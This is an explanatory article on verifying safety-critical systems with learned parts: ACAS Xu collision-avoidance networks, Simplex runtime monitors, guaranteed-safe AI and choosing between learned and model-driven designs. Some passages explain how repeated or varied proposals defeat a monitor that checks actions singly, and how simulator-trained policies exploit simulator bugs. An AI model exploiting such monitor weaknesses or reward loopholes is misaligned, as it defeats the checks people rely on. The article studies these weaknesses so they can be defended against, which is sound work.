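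After full training, the large network's preferred advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million. The network was also 50 times slower than the table. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories, which ran slightly faster than the table.

The small networks were less safe at first. In 10 million simulated encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise, the probability of a near-collision was 1.47 in 10,000 with the table and 1.85 in 10,000 with the networks. One cause was a penalty that created sharp jumps in the table's scores, which networks reproduce badly. The team removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the networks' output.

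Another cause was that the table, with its 600 million numbers, wasn't the whole policy. The real system adjusts the table's scores before choosing an advisory, for example to stop strong alerts from ending too early. The team had first trained the networks to imitate the unadjusted advice, and the networks exaggerated the gaps between scores so much that the adjustments had little effect. Once the team trained them to preserve the adjusted choice, the probability fell to 1.45 in 10,000. That is too close to the table's figure to show that either is safer, and the networks reversed the direction of their advice more often than the table did (3.1% against 2.7%).

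The networks aren't always wrong when they differ from the table. In one simulated encounter, they alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision that the table allowed.

### Ten properties of single decisions

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues tested their proof tool on an early set of 45 of these networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. They wrote ten properties that sensible advice should have and looked for inputs that would violate them. Some properties applied to nearly all the networks and others to only one, which made 171 checks. The tool proved the property in 130 checks, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in 5.

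The tool proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead under specified conditions. It also proved, in a check that took more than five hours, that a network advises a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left.

Of the 36 violations, 35 were of a single property, which stated that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so the advisory changes less often. Since the fault was in the property rather than the networks, these 35 results are closer to validation than to verification.

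The remaining violation was a real discrepancy between a network and the table. After a weak left turn, when the aircraft are far apart in height, the network should either advise continuing that turn or report "clear of conflict". The tool found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues note that their tool used rounded arithmetic for speed, with safeguards that reduce rounding errors but don't rule out a wrong result. A more important limitation is that all ten properties concern single decisions, and none is about collisions.

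### Flying the networks in closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the 45 networks keep aircraft apart. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Under these favourable conditions, a slow pilot or a noisy sensor could not explain a failure.

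The researchers divided positions, speeds and headings into small cells and rounded each state to its cell before running a network. They started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They had found a dangerous encounter if any search reached a starting point outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, and if none did, the system with rounding was safe.

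The hope was to prove safety over the whole range of speeds, but the search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. The near-collision also happened when the same encounter was flown without rounding. In one case, a slow-moving aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came within range but still didn't get away. Alerting at a greater distance might fix this.

In a more worrying case, a fast intruder came from behind while the aircraft was already moving away from its path, and the networks turned the aircraft back into that path. Bak and Tran observe that a system can reduce the total number of near-collisions in simulation and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened. The table's advice to stop climbing also caused a near-collision of this kind.

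Another near-collision seems to have come from how the developers represented direction. An intruder directly behind the aircraft has an angle of either 180° or −180°, so a tiny movement can make this input jump from one end of its range to the other. A few seconds before the near-collision, this jump coincided with a switch from a weak left turn to a strong right one. People decide how to represent the angle, even though the system that uses it is learned.

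Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Those speeds are at least 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof applies only to the networks with rounding. Without rounding, they found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. The researchers simulated encounters in which the two aircraft gradually lose their vertical separation, running 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each. They found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so a team running one batch would have about a 93% chance of seeing none. In all 150 million runs, no aircraft involved in a near-collision flew faster than 343 feet per second, far below the 964 feet per second that the backward search found.

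The paper's title attributes the near-collisions to the compression, but the experiment doesn't show whether the networks or the original table caused them. A network that perfectly imitated a table with a dangerous entry would also be dangerous, and Bak and Tran compared their method with simulations, not with the table's advice in the same encounters.

### What the checks assumed about pilots and traffic

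The three main checks covered different parts of the problem.

| | Jeannin and colleagues | *Reluplex* | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Run 13 tables, vertical advice | 45 early networks, turn advice | 45 early networks, turn advice |
| Requirement | No near-collision | Ten properties of single decisions | No near-collision |
| Response to advice | As advised, after an assumed delay | Not included | Exact and immediate |
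| Intruder | Straight flight | One moment only | Straight flight |
| Sensors | Perfect | Not included | Perfect |

None of them could show how often real pilots ignore an advisory or respond late. They also left out intruders that manoeuvre, perhaps on the advice of their own collision avoidance systems. Jeannin and colleagues mention a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, that resulted from conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control. A proof that assumes the pilot always obeys the system does not cover that kind of accident, whether the advice comes from a table or a network.

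Simulations with sensor noise and varied encounters cover some of this, but only by sampling. Proofs can also allow for less predictable behaviour. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) uses hybrid games, which treat the parties in an encounter as players whose choices may conflict. A proof is more convincing if it holds against a stronger opponent, but somebody still has to decide which moves the players may make, and only records of real flights can show whether pilots keep to those moves.

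The networks copy the table's scores, so they also reflect its assumptions about pilots. If pilots responded more slowly than assumed, engineers could change the explicit model and recalculate the table, but developers would then have to retrain all 45 networks.

They would also have to repeat the proofs, because the results in *Reluplex* apply only to the networks tested. Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions are formulas that leave the delay and acceleration as variables, so other researchers can apply them to new tables. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reused the first theorem to show how a safety proof can carry over when engineers rewrite part of a design. The new proof keeps the original assumptions, so it adds no evidence about how pilots behave.

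### An easier case than most

The ACAS Xu networks were easier to check than most learned systems because the table gave the expected answer at 120 million points. Julian and colleagues could therefore calculate exactly how often their large network differed from the table at those points. Nobody has a table of correct answers for every image a car's camera might capture, so verifying a learned policy is usually harder than this case suggests.

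It also shows that a written policy settles little. The networks had one to imitate, but Bak and Tran found the near-collisions without it, using equations of motion and a definition of a near-collision. The check on the passenger-aircraft table had the same basis. In both versions, researchers found the most serious faults by comparing the advice with its physical consequences. This supports the idea that a requirement for the whole system can partly make up for a missing policy.

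The networks' small number of inputs was just as important. Bak and Tran made the networks manageable by rounding each state, and they point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. Their method works for a network of any size, but it can't handle camera images because the number of combinations to check grows too fast as inputs are added.

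## Systems that combine learned and modelled parts

Few practical systems are purely learned or purely model-driven. Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that neither approach is enough for self-driving cars and similar machines, because traditional model-based engineering can't cope with the complexity of their surroundings, and systems that learn the whole task, from sensors to controls, are too hard to explain for critical uses. They recommend hybrids, in which engineers use each method for the parts it suits. A hybrid still has to be verified and validated, but the difficulties differ from those of a purely learned or purely modelled system, and they depend on how the learned and modelled parts fit together.

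### Learned perception and a model-based planner

In the hybrid that Sifakis and Harel discuss, neural networks interpret the sensor data. The system uses the results to build an explicit model of its surroundings, with the positions and speeds of nearby cars and pedestrians. A model-based planner then uses this model to choose what to do.

Suppose the emergency brake keeps the engineer's rule but gets the distance to the obstacle from a camera and a network. The proof must now also assume that the network never overestimates the distance by more than the 2-metre margin. At 20 m/s, the car needs 30 metres to stop and should start braking at 32, so an overestimate of 6.7% uses up the margin, while at 40 m/s an overestimate of only 1.8% uses it up.

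This premise gives the network its first precise requirement, which can be written without understanding the network. Showing that the network meets it is much harder, because a tester needs the true distance in every scene and the network must first detect the obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby report that methods for proving a network robust had not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector, and a robust network can still be wrong.

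The requirement for perception must also cover consistency over time, not only accuracy in single images. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, then alternated between classifying her as "other" and as a vehicle before classifying her as a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the changing labels prevented the tracking software from establishing her path. A car whose planner relies on such paths could therefore hit her even if the planner had no faults.

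In this design, most of the verification problem is in perception. The planner's cost function and equations of motion still need validation, as they would even with perfect sensors.

### A learned proposer behind a monitor

In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, the learned part is an unverified controller that proposes actions. A separate runtime monitor checks each proposed action and allows it only if a simple, verified fallback could still take over afterwards. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.

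Suppose a learned driver proposes an action every 0.1 s, and the engineer's brake is the fallback. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 34.2 metres from a stationary obstacle. If it coasts for one step, it covers 2 metres and has 32.2 metres left, just over the 32 metres the brake needs. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it has 32.19 metres left, but the brake needs 32.55 metres at the new speed. The monitor therefore allows coasting and rejects acceleration.

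If the fallback can stop the car now, it will still be able to after any action the monitor allows. When the monitor rejects a proposed action, the fallback stops the car. This proof holds for a network of any size.

A system with a trustworthy monitor can still need a learned part, because the monitor only has to recognize safe actions, which is often far easier than finding good ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can check that, however the aircraft plans its route. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, makes the related point that conventional software would probably be the better choice if a simple algorithm could find the right decision for every input.

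Planners for self-driving cars often divide the work in a similar way. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) found that developers mostly use learning for higher-level choices, such as manoeuvres, and conventional methods at lower levels as a safeguard.

The Simplex design shifts verification to a monitor and a fallback that people wrote and can analyse. It shifts validation to the explicit model that both rely on, which in the example includes the braking figure of 8 m/s² and the measured distance.

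### When the argument survives a new network

Much of the appeal of a monitor is that developers could retrain or replace the learned part without repeating the safety argument.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when the safety argument can rest on the monitor alone. They also show that a common way of certifying monitors breaks it. In this pattern, a statistical test examines each proposed action separately, and the developers show that it passes an unsafe action at most 5% of the time. But many learned systems propose another action when the monitor rejects one, or generate several and use one that passes. If ten proposals are all unsafe and the test errs independently on each, the probability that at least one passes is

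1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

With 50 proposals it is 0.92. Varied proposals and repeated attempts are enough to defeat the monitor, even if the learned part isn't trying to.

The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the test errs on all the proposals or none, the probability stays at 5%. If it never errs on two at once, ten proposals raise the probability to 50%. A certificate that covers only single proposals doesn't distinguish between these cases.

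The remedy is for the monitor to certify a whole set of actions and bound the probability that the set contains any unsafe one. Wan and colleagues prove that this is exactly what a guarantee for every possible proposer requires. If the set contains an unsafe action, some proposer will choose it, and if it contains none, no proposer can do harm by choosing from it. Two further conditions extend the guarantee from single actions to a whole run:

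- The learned part has no other route to the controls. A rule that skips the check when the network reports high confidence would be such a route.
- The developers have shown in advance that the system stays safe if it uses only certified actions and the fallback, except with some small probability η.

The probability of a safety violation during the run is then at most η plus the sum of the monitor's error probabilities at each step. This bound does not depend on the learned part, so it still holds if someone replaces the network halfway through a drive. A worse network does affect performance, because it makes the fallback take over more often.

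The sum can grow quickly, though. If a monitor has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each decision and makes ten decisions a second, the bound reaches 3.6% in an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that keeps a range of possible states, which contains the true state throughout the run except with probability Γ. The monitor allows only actions that are safe in every state in the range. If a fixed calculation enforces this rule, the total risk is at most Γ + η. In the braking example, if the range for the obstacle's distance is 34.2 to 36 metres, the monitor must reject acceleration, although it would be safe at 36. Poor sensors therefore slow the car, but it stays safe as long as the range contains the true distance.

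No monitor can fully escape poor information. Suppose that carrying on is safe if the road behind a parked van is empty and unsafe if a pedestrian is about to step out. Let α be the probability that the monitor allows the car to carry on when the pedestrian is there, β the probability that it stops the car when the road is empty, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the observations distinguish the two situations. Wan and colleagues prove that

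α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the sensors can't detect anything behind the van, δ is 0. A monitor that lets the car carry on 90% of the time when the road is empty will then also let it carry on at least 90% of the time when a pedestrian is there. A better monitor can't solve this problem, but the designers can put up a fence to keep pedestrians off the road, or have the car slow down to a speed that is safe whether or not a pedestrian is there.

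These results are theorems in a draft paper that contains no experiments. They also assume a correct account of which actions are safe in which states, and in practice that account comes from an explicit model.

### Computing the verdict or learning it

A monitor can itself be a learned network. *DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps a car meet two simple requirements, staying on the drivable area and not hitting other vehicles. One network proposed a driving plan, and another used camera images to predict a map of the road and the vehicles on it. A fixed geometric calculation then checked whether the plan broke either requirement on that map. If it did, or came within 0.4 metres of doing so, the system generated a second plan and switched to it if it was sufficiently better.

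On 12,146 scenes from a driving benchmark, the analytic check raised the average score by 0.30 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). The best learned checkers, which judged the same plans from visual features, raised it by 0.23 and 0.26 points. No learned checker was significantly better than the analytic one, and Yu and colleagues don't claim that the analytic check was significantly better either. The gaps of 0.04 and 0.07 points are small compared with the width of that confidence interval.

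In a more direct comparison, a learned checker received the same predicted map as the analytic one and was trained on 66,385 labelled plans. The two differed by 0.01 points, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to +0.14. The analytic checker needed no labelled plans, and anyone can read its calculation, so the tie is a good argument for calculating the verdict directly when the rule is known.

The remaining errors came mainly from the predicted maps. Yu and colleagues also tested a version of the driving policy that had already been trained on the check's results. Checking its plans on the true map added 0.08 points, while checking them on the predicted map added nothing measurable. As with the camera-fed brake, errors in perception limit how well an exact rule works.

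On a set of difficult scenes, the rule itself missed 37% of the departures from the drivable area and 21% of the collisions that the benchmark's official checks found, even when it was given the true map. One reason is that it represents the car by five points, the corners and the centre, on a grid of 0.4-metre squares, so it can miss a small overlap between two of the points. The calculation is easy to read, but someone still has to judge whether five points are enough.

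This system has no verified fallback, so it is not a Simplex design. If both plans look unsafe, the car still follows one of them. In the test on the original driving policy, switching plans fixed serious failures in 53 scenes and caused new ones in 9.

### Policies trained in a simulator

Developers often train a driving policy by trial and error in a simulator, because doing so in a real car could cause thousands of crashes. The resulting policy is opaque, and its behaviour also depends on the simulator's assumptions, such as a braking deceleration of 8 m/s².

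A policy trained in a simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. The simulation with 0.1-second steps described earlier gives a braking distance of 24 metres from 20 m/s, instead of the true 25. If developers train a policy in it with a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty only for collisions, the policy will tend to brake as late as the simulator allows, about 29 metres from the obstacle once the delay is included. A real car needs 30 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 14 km/h. The engineer's rule has a margin that would absorb this error, but training removes the margin because it earns no reward in the simulator.

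Schadd, Berman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of 20 military applications, that policies may learn to exploit bugs in the simulator. A fault found in a policy may therefore come from the simulator, which developers may have to check again. The review describes comparison with benchmark policies, such as the rules already in use, as the main way to validate a learned policy. But if the comparison uses the same simulator, a policy that exploits a bug could easily outperform the benchmark.

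Some simulators are also hard to validate. Schadd and colleagues note that military modellers often lack data on basic quantities, such as how often weapon systems are available. Hu and colleagues explain that a driving policy that performs perfectly in simulation can fail on the road because of small differences in sensor noise, vehicle dynamics or the behaviour of other road users.

A common remedy is to vary the simulator during training, for instance by giving each simulated road a different grip. This discourages the policy from relying on one exact value, but someone has to choose the range, and training can't vary features the simulator lacks, such as hills. Testing the policy in a second, independently built simulator may expose its reliance on a bug in the first.

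### Acting safely under several models

In a fourth design, a verified planner uses a description of how the world behaves that is learned from data. This reverses the division of labour in a system with learned perception and a model-based planner. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) presents a small-scale version and a method for staying safe when some of the explicit models are wrong.

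One method starts with several candidate models, each with a proof of which actions are safe if that model is true. The system takes only actions that are safe under all the candidate models. After each action, it checks the result against each model's equations and discards any model that doesn't fit.

Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether a car's brakes deliver 100%, 75% or 50% of the deceleration the computer requests. Under these three models, a car travelling at 20 m/s and requesting 8 m/s² must start braking 32, 40 or 57 metres from an obstacle, so at first it must allow 57 metres. The car then brakes gently on a clear road, requesting 2 m/s² and measuring 1.5 m/s². Only the 75% model fits this measurement, so from then on 40 metres is enough. One version of the method favours safe actions that help distinguish between the models.

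Fulton and Platzer prove that such a system never violates its safety requirement if one of the starting models is accurate and there is always an action that is safe under every remaining model. In a simulated cruise-control task with an unknown error in the acceleration, the method avoided every violation and had 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method over 1,000 training runs.

The proof depends heavily on the starting set containing the accurate model. If the brakes deliver only 40%, the gentle test refutes all three models. In Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm, an action is allowed if it is safe under every remaining model, so when no models remain, every action is allowed. An engineer would need to add a fallback for this case. Brakes that overheat and drop from 75% to 50% would also be a problem, because the system has already discarded the 50% model.

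The candidate models can come from data. For a limited class of equations, one of Fulton and Platzer's procedures takes records of a system's past behaviour and a safety requirement. It produces equations of motion, a controller and a proof that, if the equations are right, the controller meets the requirement. Fulton and Platzer stress that engineers must be able to understand the learned equations, because otherwise nobody knows what the proof guarantees.

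### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for far more capable systems. The approach uses a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. These correspond to E, Φ and the verification tool in S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The world model could be anything from a black box trained on data to a set of models that experts have fully audited.

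Critics have focused on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that nobody can model the systems involved in the most serious threats, such as human bodies, precisely enough for strong guarantees. Oreskes and colleagues made a similar argument about groundwater models.

A world model doesn't have to be precise to support a proof of safety, as long as its predictions always include what really happens. A monitor for a geofenced aircraft can use a very simple weather model if it allows for the strongest plausible wind. But wider predictions leave fewer actions that are provably safe, and for a system that gives medical advice or designs molecules there might be almost none.

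A planner can also amplify a world model's errors. If it searches thousands of plans for one that the model rates as safe, it will tend to find plans where the model is wrong, much as repeated proposals can get past a monitor that tests them one at a time. The danger is smaller if the world model covers every possibility that matters, but critics doubt that it does.

In this design, verification is a well-defined mathematical task, though it may be enormous. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about validation. If the world model is a large network, the people validating it also can't read the assumptions they are supposed to check.

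### The monitor's own assumptions

A monitor built on an explicit model inherits that model's hidden assumptions, which is a serious objection to relying on one. In the braking example, when rain limits deceleration to 5 m/s², the monitor still lets the car coast at 34.2 metres, and the fallback then brakes too late, as the engineer's rule did. The monitor and the fallback use the same wrong figure, so the fallback fails in the situation it was meant for.

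The objection is right, but a monitor's model is easier to validate than a planner's. It can be much smaller, and it can use pessimistic values because it doesn't have to find the best action. With an assumed deceleration of 4 m/s², the monitor would make the car start braking at 57 metres, which is annoying on a dry road but safe on a wet one.

A monitor can also test some assumptions during operation. Fulton and Platzer use automatically generated monitors that check whether the observed motion fits the model's equations. For example, a car could compare requested and actual deceleration every time it brakes. This check can come too late, though, because the car may have no evidence that the road is slippery until its first hard stop of the day.

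### When a component and its checker fail together

If a monitor relies on the same perception as the component it checks, one error can make both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a pedestrian whom the perception system misses is absent from the shared model of the surroundings, so a monitor that checks actions against that model cannot protect her.

Separate sensors or a separately trained network should help, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that groups of perception systems are more reliable than their individual members. However, it is hard to show how much more reliable they are. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 scenes, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. But suppose both fail only in unusually difficult scenes, which make up 1% of the total, and each fails independently in 1% of those. Each still fails once in 10,000 scenes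 overall, but they fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often.

The 3/n bound makes testing which figure is right impractical. There is little reason to expect independence, since some scenes are hard for any system. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a San Francisco accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving car, which then dragged them several yards. They doubt that any training set would have included such a scene.

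A learned checker may share other weaknesses with the component it checks, besides struggling with the same difficult scenes. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, a paper about their own company's product, warn that when one language model judges another, the two often have related training and the same blind spots. This is a reason to prefer a checker that works differently, such as a physical calculation, but such a checker doesn't help if it and the component still get their information about the surroundings from the same network.

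Comparing predictions with observations can also miss an error that affects both. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a perception system that can't detect white trucks against clouds. When there is such a truck ahead, the system builds a model of the road without it and predicts that the sensors will detect no truck. The observations match this prediction until the collision.

### Defence in layers

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should place as little trust as possible in learned components and guard them with several layers of protection, ending in one that engineers can assure by conventional means. Adelard gives similar advice for nuclear sites. It says the safety case has to rest mainly on the wider system, because it is very unlikely that anyone could build enough confidence in the AI component itself.

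Nuclear power stations have long used such layers. An ordinary control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and a separate shutdown system stops the reactor if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety requirement, but the limitation system is still useful because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

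In a car, the equivalent layers would be a learned driving system, a different learned system that detects only hazards, and a conventionally engineered emergency brake with its own simple sensors. Suppose the driving system classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake alone would detect the object late and stop the car abruptly. The middle layer, which treats every unidentified object as an obstruction, could change lanes well before that. It only needs to be reliable enough to keep emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate, not to guarantee safety.

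This argument avoids multiplying doubtful failure rates, because the guarantee comes from the last layer alone. It therefore works only for hazards that the last layer can detect and prevent. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Stopping can also be the wrong response, as when robotaxis in San Francisco got in the way of emergency services.

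Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a car several conventional safeguards, each designed for particular conditions. In traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger the brakes, while on a motorway, cameras that look further ahead could limit the speed. Another component would have to recognize the conditions and select the right safeguard. They think this task might be simple enough to do without machine learning, but the component would need the same strong assurance as the safeguards it controls.

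## Choosing an architecture

The choice between a learned and a model-driven design depends more on the task than on the general merits of either. The five questions below cover most of the considerations. They are best asked in order, because an early answer can rule out a design before anyone pays to test it.

1. Can anyone write down the required behaviour?
2. Is there an explicit model whose errors are known and bounded?
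3. What failure rate is tolerable, and can the team run enough trials to demonstrate it?
4. How fast will conditions change, and what must the team recheck after each change?
5. Who must be able to inspect or contest a decision?

A team should ask them about each part of a system separately, since a car's brakes and its camera can easily get different answers.

### What the answers favour, and what they cost

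If people can write down the required behaviour, a model-driven design can follow it directly. Writing it down also helps with a learned design, because testers can check the system against it. However, a written policy handles only the situations its writers thought of, and may do badly in others.

If nobody can write down the required behaviour, a learned system may be the only option, and its data then serves as the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. For example, one program for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

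Almost every engineering task has some explicit model, so the choice depends on whether anyone knows how wrong that model can be. If measurements show that cars on the relevant roads can always brake at 4 m/s² or more, an engineer can design for 4 and prove that the car stops in time. However, this design is pessimistic. At 72 km/h, an automatic brake designed for 4 m/s² intervenes 57 metres from the obstacle. A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² needs only 40 metres, so she could sensibly wait until she is 45 metres away, but the car would override her every time. A model of when a pedestrian will decide to cross has no such error limit, so a proof based on it gives little assurance.

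The 3/n bound gives a quick estimate of how many trials the team must run without a failure, which is three divided by the tolerable failure rate. A team that can run that many trials is free to pick whichever design performs best, even if nobody understands how it works. Otherwise it needs other evidence, usually a proof about a written rule or about a monitor around a learned part. The drawback is that the resulting system sometimes intervenes when it doesn't need to.

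When a change is easy to describe, such as a new speed limit, an engineer can edit an explicit model and rerun the proof, whereas a learned system may need new data, retraining and a new test record. Learning works better where developers can't list the changes in advance. The National Academies call places like public roads open worlds, where a system will meet new kinds of vehicles or objects even within its operational design domain. Developers there need to keep collecting data, retraining and testing for as long as the system is in use. If a full test takes six weeks and they retrain every month, each version will be replaced before its test is finished.

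A person who is refused money needs a reason that she can dispute, and an accident investigator needs to know why a car braked. Both are better served by written rules or a learned function small enough to read. These designs are not always less accurate, so a team should measure any loss before ruling them out. In the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues, the readable method was slightly more accurate than the less readable ones.

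### Three cases

The table applies the questions to three systems. The volumes, tolerances and costs are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same with real figures.

| | Emergency braking | Reading chest X-rays | Deciding benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour | Mostly written | Known only from examples | Written in law |
| Explicit model | Good for brakes, poor for pedestrians | None | The law itself |
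| Trials needed | 30 million hours | 7,700 X-rays | 3,000 files |
| Typical change | Different tyres | A new X-ray machine | A new law |
| Who inspects | Accident investigators | Doctors | Claimants and courts |
| Choice | Written braking rule, with a restricted learned part | Learned reader, with a doctor | Written rules, with staff for matters of judgement |

#### Emergency braking

Suppose a manufacturer has 500,000 cars on the road, each driven 300 hours a year, for a total of 150 million hours. It will tolerate 15 false full-force stops a year across the fleet, or one per 10 million hours. To show that the system meets this limit, it needs 30 million hours of driving without a false stop. A hundred test cars running day and night would take 34 years. Customers' cars would cover the same hours in about ten weeks, but that would mean testing the system on customers.

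A human can't step in either. Emergency braking, the main example in *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), has to work faster than people can react.

Engineers can use the equations of motion to prove that the car brakes early enough, so the decision to brake should be a written rule. The proof doesn't cover false detections, though. If a network that recognizes obstacles in camera images could trigger full braking, the manufacturer would again need 34 years of testing.

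The solution is to limit what the network can do. Suppose it can brake at no more than 4 m/s² for one second, and full braking requires a radar detection. A false alarm from the camera then slows the car by at most 14 km/h. The manufacturer might accept 1,500 of these a year, or one in 100,000 hours, and could demonstrate that rate with the hundred test cars in about four months. The restriction reduces performance somewhat, but one second of such braking still slows a car from 50 to 36 km/h before impact, which cuts the energy of the collision by about half.

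The radar still has to meet the stricter target. If earlier vehicle models used the same radar and the same rule in similar traffic, their hours on the road count as trials. A network's hours would count too, as long as nobody had retrained it.

The choice changes if the car must also avoid hitting pedestrians who step off the kerb. At 50 km/h, it must start braking 17.5 metres away, including the 2-metre margin, and it covers that distance in 1.3 seconds. Someone standing 1.5 metres from the lane can walk into it in 0.8 seconds. A rule that prevents every such collision at this speed would brake for everybody who stands near the kerb. To avoid that, the car has to drive more slowly or predict who is about to step out. Nobody has a reliable explicit model of who will step out, so the prediction would have to be learned, and its errors would need separate limits.

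#### Reading chest X-rays

No one can specify in pixel values what early pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, so a hospital that wants a program to find it has little choice but to use a learned one. The hospital then has to work out whether it can check that program.

Suppose the program should catch about 90% of patients with the disease, and the hospital wants to know the true figure to within 3 percentage points. By the standard formula, with 95% confidence, this takes

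1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

The hospital needs about 385 X-rays that show the disease. If 5% of X-rays show it, the hospital needs about 7,700 in total, which it can collect in under six weeks at 200 a day. Two radiologists who each spend two minutes on every image would need about 510 hours between them to determine which ones show the disease, so their time is probably the largest expense.

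Unlike a driver about to hit something, a doctor has time to look at each image and can make the final decision. Leaving the decision to the doctor limits the harm from the program's mistakes, although doctors may start to rely on the program, and it saves them less time. The program has to be tested again for each new X-ray machine, which is practical every few years but not every month.

Now suppose the hospital wants the program to clear healthy patients without a doctor seeing their images, and will tolerate one missed cancer in 100,000 X-rays. To show that the program meets this limit, the hospital would need to test it on 300,000 X-rays, four years' worth, without a miss. It would then have to follow the patients to find out who had cancer. The program may be as good as before, but the hospital can't show that it is good enough for this use.

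A narrower task could also change the design. Doctors have long used a written rule that a heart is enlarged if it takes up more than half the width of the chest on a standard X-ray. A network can outline the heart and the chest, and a formula can then compare their widths. A doctor who doubts the result can measure both widths with a ruler.

#### Deciding benefit claims

An authority that decides a million claims a year already has a specification, because the law defines who qualifies and for how much. A neural network trained on past decisions might be right 99% of the time, but it would still make 10,000 wrong decisions a year. The people affected would not get a reason they could check against the law.

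Written rules can be wrong too, as Robodebt showed. But a faulty rule makes the same mistake for everyone in the same circumstances, and a lawyer who is allowed to read it can find the mistake. To test the program, staff could recalculate 3,000 randomly chosen files by hand, which would take 1,500 hours at half an hour each. If they found no errors, the authority could claim an error rate of at most one in 1,000, which still allows 1,000 wrong decisions a year. The test therefore can't replace reading the rules, only add to it.

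The strongest argument for written rules here is that the law can change on a set date. If parliament raises the earnings limit from 1 July, a programmer only has to change one number. A network would have no past decisions under the new law to learn from on that day.

Written rules lose almost no accuracy, because the correct answer is whatever the law says. Their drawback is that they need detailed facts, such as earnings for each of 26 fortnights instead of one yearly total. Staff should decide legal tests that depend on judgement, such as whether two people live together as a couple.

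A learned model is a better choice than written rules if the authority only wants to know which files to examine first. The law doesn't set the order, and a bad pick wastes an hour of staff time and troubles an honest claimant. Suppose staff can examine 20,000 files a year. If 5% of all files contain an overpayment, picking at random finds 1,000. If 20% of the files the model ranks highest contain one, following its ranking finds 4,000. Staff should still examine some random files, because otherwise they will never learn what the ranking misses. If anyone starts to treat a high score as proof of a debt, the authority is using the model to decide claims and needs written rules instead.

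### When a learned part can't pass

Rueß and Burton list four options for engineers who can't show that a learned function is safe. The first is to restrict the function so that its failures are rarer, less severe or easier for people to control, for example by limiting the camera network to gentle braking.

Engineers can also collect driving scenarios, from real and simulated vehicles, until the collection seems to cover everything the car will meet. This is expensive, and Rueß and Burton say it is unclear when to stop. Alternatively, they can add a conventional safe channel and a runtime monitor that switches to it, as in the Simplex design.

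Finally, they can abandon the learned prototype and go back to well-understood control techniques. Rueß and Burton recommend considering this if a complete safety argument for the learned version would be impossible or too expensive, and a conventional version would be safe and perform well enough. Teams probably do this less often than they should, since by then they have spent a lot on a prototype that works well in demonstrations.

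Rueß and Burton don't think these options are enough in the long run. They expect the options to work only for a fairly small class of systems with limited autonomy, and not for machines that keep learning while they operate. For those machines, they want the system to measure its own uncertainty and act on it. For example, if a car's estimate of another vehicle's position is too uncertain, the car would observe the vehicle again before choosing how to brake. A safety case would then justify the remaining uncertainty.

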